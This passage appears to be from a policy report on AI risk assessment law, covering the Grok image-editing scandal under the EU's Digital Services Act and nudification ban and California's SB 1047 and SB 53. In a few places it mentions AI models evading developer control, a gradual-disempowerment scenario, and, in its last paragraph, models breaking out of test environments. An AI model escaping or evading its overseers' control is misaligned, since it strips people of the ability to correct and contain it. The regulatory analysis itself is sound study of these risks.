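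Official guidance on the Code has also covered other matters. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the rules on who inside a company should own, monitor and check its systemic risks. The Commission says signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

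The AI Office could draw attention to discrimination before the next review. Measure 2.1 requires developers to take account of relevant information that the Office publishes or sends them. If the Office ran the test with the rewritten CVs on a few leading models and published the results, every signatory would have to consider them when compiling its list of risks, though it could still conclude that the risk wasn't specific to advanced capabilities.

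## Grok's image editing: harm to people who never used the system

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X made millions of sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot of X's parent company, xAI. Many were altered photographs of real women and children, who had not used Grok themselves. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers are only asked to consider images of this kind.

### From launch to restriction

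Anyone could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph, and the result appeared on X for everyone to see. X introduced the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, count more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

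Users asked Grok to undress women in images, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Their targets included actresses, musicians and Sweden's deputy prime minister, as well as ordinary X users. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that someone turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini.

Complaints were in the news within days. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), but Futurism points out that they could still use it to undress people in images. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions and said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

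A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children that researchers had found in a sample were still on X on 15 January, and some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

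### How many images

The two main estimates come from *The New York Times* and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate and disinformation.

| | *The New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
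| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. The Center also used AI to help classify its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualised images in the Center's sample of 20,000, which the Center scaled up to about three million.

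With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The definition matters much more, because the Center counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person had agreed to the picture, so the total may include some that people made of themselves. Even so, the scale was new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

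The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images. Scaling up from these gives about 23,000 images, with a margin of error from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and includes images of children in swimwear, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

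### A risk assessment for a whole platform

X already had a legal duty to look for this kind of harm under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to very large platforms like X. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from the design, operation and use of their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 then requires platforms to reduce the risks they have found. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the assessment must be diligent, and the measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.

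If a platform plans to add a function that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks, it must assess that function before launch, without waiting for the annual assessment, and send the European Commission a separate report.

This kind of assessment fits Grok better than the two in the AI Act. Unlike a fundamental rights impact assessment, it doesn't need a deployer who has named a use. It also covers the setting in which a model operates, which a developer testing the model alone may not know. The assessor starts with a service and asks what people could do with it and to whom, including people who aren't customers.

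None of the three annual reports X had produced under these rules assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included it because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The reports did cover child sexual abuse material in general, which X called a "highly adversarial area", but X considered its controls adequate and rated the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Its discussion of protecting minors was mostly about checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which can protect children who use X but not a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

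The platform decides what belongs to its service and whether a new function is likely to have a critical impact. If it gets either judgement wrong, its report can look complete but omit the service's most dangerous feature. A provider can do something similar under the AI Act by describing its chatbot's purpose vaguely.

### The Commission's case

In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission describes the formal proceedings that it opened on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it submitted the separate report before launch. The Commission says the risks "seem to have materialised". At the same time, it widened an investigation opened in December 2023 to cover the systems that recommend posts to users. Ireland's media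 regulator is taking part, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce the law at all, and the Commission appears not to have issued preliminary findings. Such cases are slow, and the preliminary findings that the Commission announced against Meta that same day came in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. If the Commission finds a breach by X, it can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X's €120 million fine from late 2025 belongs to an earlier case, in which the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

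### What an assessor could have written on 28 December

If X had asked someone to assess the editing feature the day before its launch, the assessor could easily have described the people it would harm as people in photographs, above all women and children. The assessor could not have listed them individually, because they included anyone whose photograph a user could find. But an assessor can choose safeguards for such a group without knowing any names, and can consult organisations that support victims of image abuse.

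The harm was also familiar. Sites for making fake nude pictures had existed for years, and five months earlier the Code of Practice had listed such images as an example of a risk. A tester could have tested for this harm in a few minutes by giving Grok a colleague's photograph, with permission, and asking it to put the colleague in a bikini.

Several kinds of assessment could have led someone to that test. A recognisable photograph is personal data, so Snap's method of tracing data through its chatbot, My AI, would have been useful. Applied to Grok, it would have shown one person supplying a photograph of another and an altered copy appearing in public without anyone asking the person in it, although it did not show Snap what teenagers would talk about with My AI. A developer testing the model could also have discovered that it would undress people in photographs, though perhaps not that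 the results would go straight onto a social network. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

A fundamental rights impact assessment would not have helped, because no deployer had to write one yet and the AI Act does not list generating images as a high-risk use.

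The risk assessment under the Digital Services Act should have caught the danger, because X controlled both the feature and the platform where the pictures appeared. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's later amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the platform risk assessment as the "first point of entry" for AI built into very large platforms.

For adults, the case supports the view that risk comes from how a system is used. A woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit and a stranger who wants to see her in one can send Grok the same photograph and the same words. The difference is her consent, which the photograph doesn't show. For sexual images of children, consent makes no difference, and a developer doesn't need to know who is asking to test whether the model will produce them.

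### Missed or accepted

It is unclear from X's reports, which omit the risk, whether the company failed to notice it or noticed it and went ahead. An organisation can have a reason to leave out a known risk, because recording it creates a duty to reduce it.

X's conduct after launch is easier to judge, because by 3 January it knew, or at least the Grok account was telling the public, that the safeguards had failed. X took another five or six days to limit the feature to paying users and eleven days to restrict, for all users, edits that undressed people. On the newspaper's lower estimate, Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or about a million over five days of delay. X could have prevented these by switching the feature off, without a better risk assessment.

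The evidence for the period before launch is circumstantial. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small might miss things, but management decided to keep it that small. X also gained from the attention. On 6 January its head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures. X and xAI did not answer the newspaper's questions, but X has said publicly that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

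In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh adds that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research into it by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems. A company that wanted to identify the risk would have found that research useful. Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value. This conclusion goes further than the public evidence about X's motives, but the harm was so well known and so easy to test for that a simple oversight is hard to believe.

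A company that overlooks a risk needs better questions, wider consultation or more testing, but if it identifies the risk and accepts it, a regulator must be able to penalise the company for doing so. Snap's first assessment of My AI was an earlier example of such acceptance, since it rated the risk to teenagers as high but contained no measures specific to them.

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of inadequately assessing the risk of scam advertisements and, separately, of doing too little about it. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged through its first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest the findings. If they hold, they show that a company can report a risk every year while users keep losing money to it.

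### Banning one use

European politicians responded to Grok by proposing to ban tools that make sexualized deepfakes. By early February, countries including Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were backing the idea, according to *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU added the ban to the AI Act in July, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

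The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to produce such material, as an app that advertises "nudification" (removing the clothes from a photograph) clearly is.
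- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The AI Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so the ban on deployers wouldn't cover most of the X users who typed the requests. Criminal law may still apply to them.

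For a nudification app, the prohibition replaces the assessment. Legislators have already identified the harm and weighed the risk, so nobody has to predict the harm and no manager can decide to accept the remaining risk. A provider cannot make the app legal by documenting it carefully.

A general image editor is different because it also has harmless uses, such as removing a lamp post from a holiday photograph. The European Parliament and Council say the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make or alter images. An editor's provider must therefore still carry out an assessment, though a much narrower one than an open-ended search for what could go wrong. The provider has to find out whether the system can produce the forbidden material, anticipate how people will try to get round the safeguards, compare those safeguards with the state of the art, and respond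 when someone defeats them. The preamble lists filters, refusal training and abuse detection among the possible measures. It also allows for legitimate testing with child abuse material where national law provides a defence, since providers would otherwise risk a breach by checking their own safeguards.

This second situation also closes the gap that Boine and Rolnick identify in "intended purpose". A provider gains nothing by calling its product an assistant for everything, because the legal test covers facts about both the model and the product, including the system's design, training, capabilities and user-facing functions as well as its purpose.

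The law is less clear about how effective the safeguards must be. They must prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing it, but the law sets no numerical threshold. If users asked again for 1.8 million forbidden images and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of the requests, Grok would still produce 1,800. Before the law was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone bypasses them. It was particularly worried about developers of open-source AI, who can't control a model once other people have downloaded it. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system.

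A prohibition also needs a sharper boundary than an assessment does, and this one permits many of Grok's pictures. The rule on adults does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. The ban would therefore usually allow a stranger to edit a picture of a woman so that she appears in an ordinary bikini, even though such edits helped to cause the scandal and are included in the Center's figure of three million. An assessor under the Digital Services Act can count them as gender-based violence or harm to well-being without deciding exactly how much of the body is visible. X still needs to carry out that broader assessment, and the Commission still needs to enforce the requirement.

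The ban covers many services that the platform assessment does not. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found about one in six of the women "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. That figure includes old search results and pages that only link a politician's name to a nudification tool. They found manipulated images online of eight members, all women. They point out that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, and that victims have to find and report the pictures themselves.

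Those sites may be difficult to reach with any European law. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on the day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the Commission evidently expects to need larger companies' help. It says in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they properly assessed the risk that their services lead people to these tools. National authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban itself.

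Vergnolle wonders whether the EU should have enforced its existing law more vigorously instead of writing a new one. The ban does make violations easier to prove, because regulators can show that a system produces forbidden pictures without arguing about how carefully the company considered the risks beforehand. But the Commission needs a company's consent to use information obtained from it under one law to enforce the other, which makes the two laws harder to combine.

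The ban also came eleven months after X launched the feature, and it covers only the harm that Grok had already made obvious. It does not cover using the same editor to put a real person at a crime scene or to add bruises to a photograph for a false insurance claim. The provider or the platform still has to anticipate the danger of those uses.

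## California's frontier AI laws: assessing catastrophe without a use or an affected group

The EU banned AI "nudification" after Grok had already made millions of sexualised pictures, so legislators knew what the harm looked like and who suffered it. California's legislators have been writing rules for disasters that haven't happened, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Both bills were meant to make the developers of frontier models look for catastrophic risks in the models themselves, whatever the models are for and whoever uses them.

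### The bill Newsom vetoed and the law he signed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally.

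The assessment extended to "derivatives", which included copies that other people had combined with their own software or fine-tuned (trained further on extra data) up to a set limit. A developer would therefore have had to consider what others might build from its model. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which is the argument for assessing a system's use. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those the bill covered. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is hard to reconcile with waiting until a system is deployed before assessing it.

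Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Like the vetoed bill, it selects models by computation, regardless of the setting in which people use them, so it doesn't address the objection about high-risk environments. It differs mainly in that it requires much less of developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning |
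| Developers | Anyone who trains such a model | Main duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage by listed routes, or anything comparably grave | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by three routes |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden; the developer must publish a report by the release date |
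| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | For a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the training computation | Up to $1 million per violation |

The vetoed bill would have set a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first harmful violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train. Earlier drafts of SB 53 were also stricter. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators made changes to win over opponents, such as dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

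New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, limits this to incidents in which the model does one of three things:

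- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition specifies a number of victims, but not which group they belong to or what the model is used for. A developer can therefore start testing without knowing either. It can test whether a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, and the test is the same whether the model will be built into a tax program or a chemistry tutor.

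A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt. Information is also exempt if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. If other foundation models counted, each developer could excuse its own chatbot by pointing to a competitor's.

The second item on the list applies only when nobody is supervising the model, so it probably doesn't cover a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. This gap is odd given that some models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, have strong hacking skills. SB 1047 would have covered models that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

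The word "foreseeable" could also exclude some emergent hazards, because a developer has no duty to assess a danger that no one could have foreseen. How much a developer can foresee depends partly on how hard it looks, and SB 53 doesn't set a minimum amount of testing.

### What a developer writes down

A large developer has to produce three kinds of document. The first is a "frontier AI framework", which it must publish and follow, and must review every year. The framework must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one. It must also explain how the developer uses outside assessors, protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and responds to incidents, and who inside the company makes sure that all this happens.

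The second document is a transparency report, which the developer publishes for each new or substantially changed model no later than its release. It summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer also has to list the model's intended uses, along with its supported languages and release date. In an ordinary impact assessment, everything else depends on the intended uses, but here the risk assessment doesn't.

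The third is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The company sends it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A customer's impact assessment cannot cover this stage because there is no customer yet. A model can evade its developer's control or help an employee build a weapon months before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

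Anthropic's framework, published before the law took effect, covers cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control, and uses a tiered system to evaluate capabilities. Anthropic argues that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning commitments like these as models improve and competition grows. A developer may still weaken its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

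The law largely formalises what companies were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies, and all the policies METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and that the thresholds differ in scope, precision and the risks they cover. Bengio and colleagues add that companies differ in how often they test and in how large a margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Companies also promise different responses when a model crosses a threshold, from pausing development to deleting the model.

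A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that helps at least 20% of novices complete a specified laboratory task, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if its models show concerning abilities. The attorney general could enforce the first promise but would struggle to enforce the second, because it commits the company to almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies have published fuller frameworks, but that some still lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but the gaps it describes are easy to check because the frameworks are public.

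### The same danger on an employment office's form

The hypothetical employment office from the EU example uses a chatbot to rank 40,000 jobseekers. Suppose its assessor wonders whether the chatbot's underlying model could help someone start an epidemic, and tries to record that risk in the office's fundamental rights impact assessment.

Under "people affected", the assessor can only write "everyone". The office can't consult everyone or compare outcomes between groups, and people killed in an epidemic can't appeal. Under "process", there is nothing to describe, because choosing people for training courses has no connection with growing a virus. Someone who wants a pathogen will probably use a different product or a stolen copy of the model. Under "human oversight", the assessor can mention the caseworker who reads the files near the cut-off, which helps prevent unfair rankings but would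 not prevent an epidemic.

The assessor also has no past catastrophes from which to estimate likelihood. Suppose developers have released 150 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. Dividing three by the number of trials, a statistical rule of thumb, shows with 95% confidence only that the chance is below 2% per model. This estimate assumes the next model will be like the previous 150, but people buy a new model because it can do more than earlier ones.

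The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls such events "algorithmic black swans" in a 2024 article of that name, after the term for rare events with extreme consequences. Kolt argues that companies neglect them because a developer pays for its safeguards but bears little of the cost of a disaster that spreads across society, so competition gives it little reason to spend enough. Kolt also argues that the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the early drafts of the EU AI Act dealt mainly with immediate harms. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", by analogy with how governments prepare for pandemics and financial crises without knowing when one will come.

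Some of Kolt's black swans don't kill anyone, such as systems that manipulate what people read and believe or destabilise political institutions. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, defines terms for describing such harms in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). Individual harm damages one person's interests, and collective harm damages the interests of a group's members. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as democracy or the rule of law, and is more than the sum of the harms to individuals.

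The same fault can cause individual, collective and societal harm. When tools built on one model unfairly reject applicants from an ethnic minority, an applicant who loses an interview suffers individual harm, and the minority suffers collective harm. If people conclude that merit no longer gets anyone a job, the harm becomes societal and extends to people who have never applied for one. Smuha points out that laws built around individual rights often leave societal harm without a claimant, because nobody can show a personal injury large enough to take to court.

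SB 53 doesn't solve that problem. It replaces the affected person with a number of casualties and a dollar amount of property damage, neither of which covers damage to institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual route to permanent disempowerment, in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. The paper treats this as a possibility, not a forecast. It might happen without a single incident, death or damaged building, so a developer could comply with SB 53 throughout.

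Smuha's proposals suggest that the problem is more the focus on harm to identifiable individuals than impact assessment itself. The proposals draw on environmental law and include mandatory impact assessments with public feedback, as well as rights to information and legal review for people who can't prove an individual injury. The first environmental impact statements didn't have to identify who would be harmed, and assessors came to rely on doing so only when they applied the method to privacy and human rights.

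### Twenty thousand forms marked "negligible"

Even an assessor who could estimate a single organisation's risk correctly would be right to dismiss it as negligible. Suppose that 20,000 organisations use products built on frontier models, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a disaster. If the organisations' failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2% a year (1 − 0.999999^20,000) and about 18% over ten years.

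None of the forms contains a mistake. A regulator can find the 2% only by adding up their estimates, which is impossible if the forms say "negligible" instead of giving numbers.

However, Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. Suppose each failure would kill 60 people, slightly more than SB 53's threshold. In every row of the table, each organisation's own chance of failure is one in a million.

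| How failures are related | Chance of any disaster in a year | Typical number of failures when it happens | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 2% | 1 | 60 |
| One shared flaw, which 1% of organisations trigger if it exists | About 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 12,000 |
| One shared flaw, which all of them trigger together | 1 in a million | 20,000 | 1.2 million |

The average number of deaths is the same in each row, at about 1.2 a year. A shared flaw makes a disaster less likely in any given year, because only one thing can go wrong instead of 20,000, but it makes the disaster far larger. A country can treat the injured from one accident and learn from it before the next. It can't do that with 20,000 failures at once, so most people would consider the last row much worse than the first.

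A shared flaw also undermines the one-in-a-million estimate. If failures have separate causes, some organisations will overestimate their risk and others will underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel out. With a shared flaw, every organisation's estimate depends on what the developer knows about its model. If the developer has missed the flaw and the true chance is one in a thousand, all 20,000 forms understate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

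Who should assess the risk therefore depends on how the failures are related. The 20,000 local assessors are better placed than the developer to find dangers that come from what each organisation connects to the model, such as its payment system or laboratory equipment. But if the danger comes from the model itself, one good test by the developer is more useful than all their forms. No one knows which row is closest to reality, and the answer may well differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

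SB 53's reference to a "single incident" is hard to apply to the table. If the flaw in the second row killed three people at each of 200 organisations, a court would have to decide whether the 600 deaths resulted from one incident or 200 small ones.

Risks also add up across developers. If ten developers each accept a one-in-500 chance that their models will cause a catastrophe in a given year, the public again faces a total chance of about 2%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" for this reason. Each company's framework under SB 53 covers only that company's models, and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

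### The answer from human rights practice

Human rights specialists can reply that their method already deals with rare and terrible events. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can put it right. An epidemic ranks at the top on all three. UN guidance on the principles gives severity more weight than likelihood, so a company can't dismiss a deadly risk only because it is improbable.

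The right to life also protects people whom nobody could have named beforehand. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane almost two years earlier, but the authorities had not done enough about it.

The reply is right about severity. An assessor who leaves a catastrophe off the form because it has no identifiable victims has misunderstood human rights law. But the reply works less well when the 20,000 organisations try to follow it. If severity outweighs likelihood, the employment office and every other organisation must put an epidemic at the top of their lists. The office's only option is then to refuse to buy the chatbot, which would barely reduce the danger because anyone who wants to misuse the model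 can access it elsewhere.

The Istanbul case also depended on the experts' report. The court could hold the authorities responsible for ignoring the danger only because someone had examined the tip. An employment office has no such report about its chatbot unless someone has tested the model. A developer can therefore use human rights practice to judge how seriously to take a finding about weapons, and can reasonably rank its own risks by scale, scope and remedy, but it needs testing to produce the finding.

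### The case against assessing the model

Wang and colleagues doubt that testing a general-purpose model can supply it either. They start with what makes the evaluation of a narrow tool trustworthy. The developer sets aside some data with known outcomes, runs the tool on them and counts the errors. This test is targeted because the tool has one task to measure, well-scoped because evaluators know what inputs the tool will receive, and reproducible because another evaluator using the same data and measure will get the same result. The test of the CV-ranking tool on last year's applications, which revealed the 180 lost interviews, had all three properties.

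A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues consider the link between scores on these tests and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Scores also depend on how someone words the request or fine-tunes the model, and evaluators can try only a few of the possible variations.

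Wang and colleagues use SB 1047 as an example of what they call the framing trap, which means evaluating a technology without considering the people and institutions around it. The bill would have required developers to judge, before anyone had used a model, whether it could cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues expect such tests to give a wrong picture of where harm arises, because users, product designers and organisations all influence what harm a model does.

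They also object to choosing which models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them. Such a threshold misses programs that spread misinformation using little computation and can cover harmless climate models. Developers could also evade it by training a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations. EU law on genetically modified crops was aimed at one laboratory technique, so seed producers similarly turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. California has at least planned for the threshold to become outdated. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency make them by regulation.

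Wang and colleagues would rather regulators examine the whole "risk chain", the steps from intention to disaster. For a biological weapon, somebody must have the idea, turn it into biological data such as a genome, make a live organism from it, grow and test the organism, and release it. Each step needs knowledge, money or materials, and a regulator can block the chain wherever that is easiest.

Suppose, for illustration, that of the people who want to make such a weapon, one in 100 can design it, one in ten of those can get the materials, and one in ten of those can complete the remaining steps, so one in 10,000 succeeds. If a new model lets one in ten produce a design, the proportion who succeed rises to one in 1,000. If suppliers then screen their customers better, so that only one in 100 of those with a design can get the materials, it falls back to one in 10,000. A developer that tested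 only the model would find that ten times as many people could design the weapon, but couldn't tell whether the danger to the public had grown tenfold or not at all.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. In their phishing example, whether the email was harmful depended on a web page that the model never saw. Similarly, a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may need the same protocol for growing a virus. A model that refuses both obstructs medicine, and one that tries to help only the researcher has to guess who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. In the virus example, that would mean suppliers checking their customers.

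This is a strong argument against treating a test score as the size of a risk, but a weaker one against testing. In the example, the suppliers tightened their screening because someone had discovered that a new model made designs easier to produce. Neither the employment office nor any of the other 19,999 organisations would have discovered this.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, does less for reproducibility than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. SB 1047 would have required records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat a developer's tests, while SB 53 requires only published summaries, from which the developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive details. A state agency could read a test of weapons knowledge in confidence when there are good reasons not to publish it in full, but SB 53 doesn't give any agency the right to do so.

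### Where the critics allow an exception

Wang and colleagues don't apply their argument to every risk. They accept rules aimed at the technology itself when three conditions hold, and they discuss catastrophe under the first and third.

First, rules about uses and consequences must be impractical. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but a prosecution after an epidemic comes too late, and no company could pay for the damage. Wang and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where regulators control the materials and the plants rather than wait for a meltdown.

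The second condition is that the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. Severity is hardly in doubt. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) now provides some evidence of plausibility. It refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, but doesn't establish how close any of them came. Attribution is the hardest to show, because a developer would need to establish how much the model adds to what a determined person could do with a library and a search engine. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information raises the same question.

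Third, the benefits of the rule must outweigh its burdens. SB 53 passes this test fairly easily because its burden is small. It requires a company with revenue above $500 million to write down and publish what most of its competitors were already writing down voluntarily. SB 1047 would have needed a stronger case because it could have stopped a release. A wrong prediction of catastrophe could have kept a useful model off the market, and the critics' doubts about evaluation are most serious when so much depends on the result.

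Narayanan and Kapoor allow a narrower exception. They don't exempt catastrophic risks from their general claim, but they want testers to give defenders early warning of new attack abilities. For biological weapons, this is in practice a capability evaluation, but the developer tests the model to warn other people, not to certify that it is safe.

SB 53 is only partly suited to giving useful warnings to suppliers of biological materials, hospitals and power grid operators. They get the same edited summary as everyone else, usually on the day of the release. The Office of Emergency Services learns about internal use earlier, but it has to restrict those reports to staff who need them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. The law lets companies design their own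 risk management and gives government bodies a basis for checking what the companies say. Singer and colleagues also want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The vetoed ideas return

In September 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed laws to certify independent organisations that review AI models and to register AI auditors.

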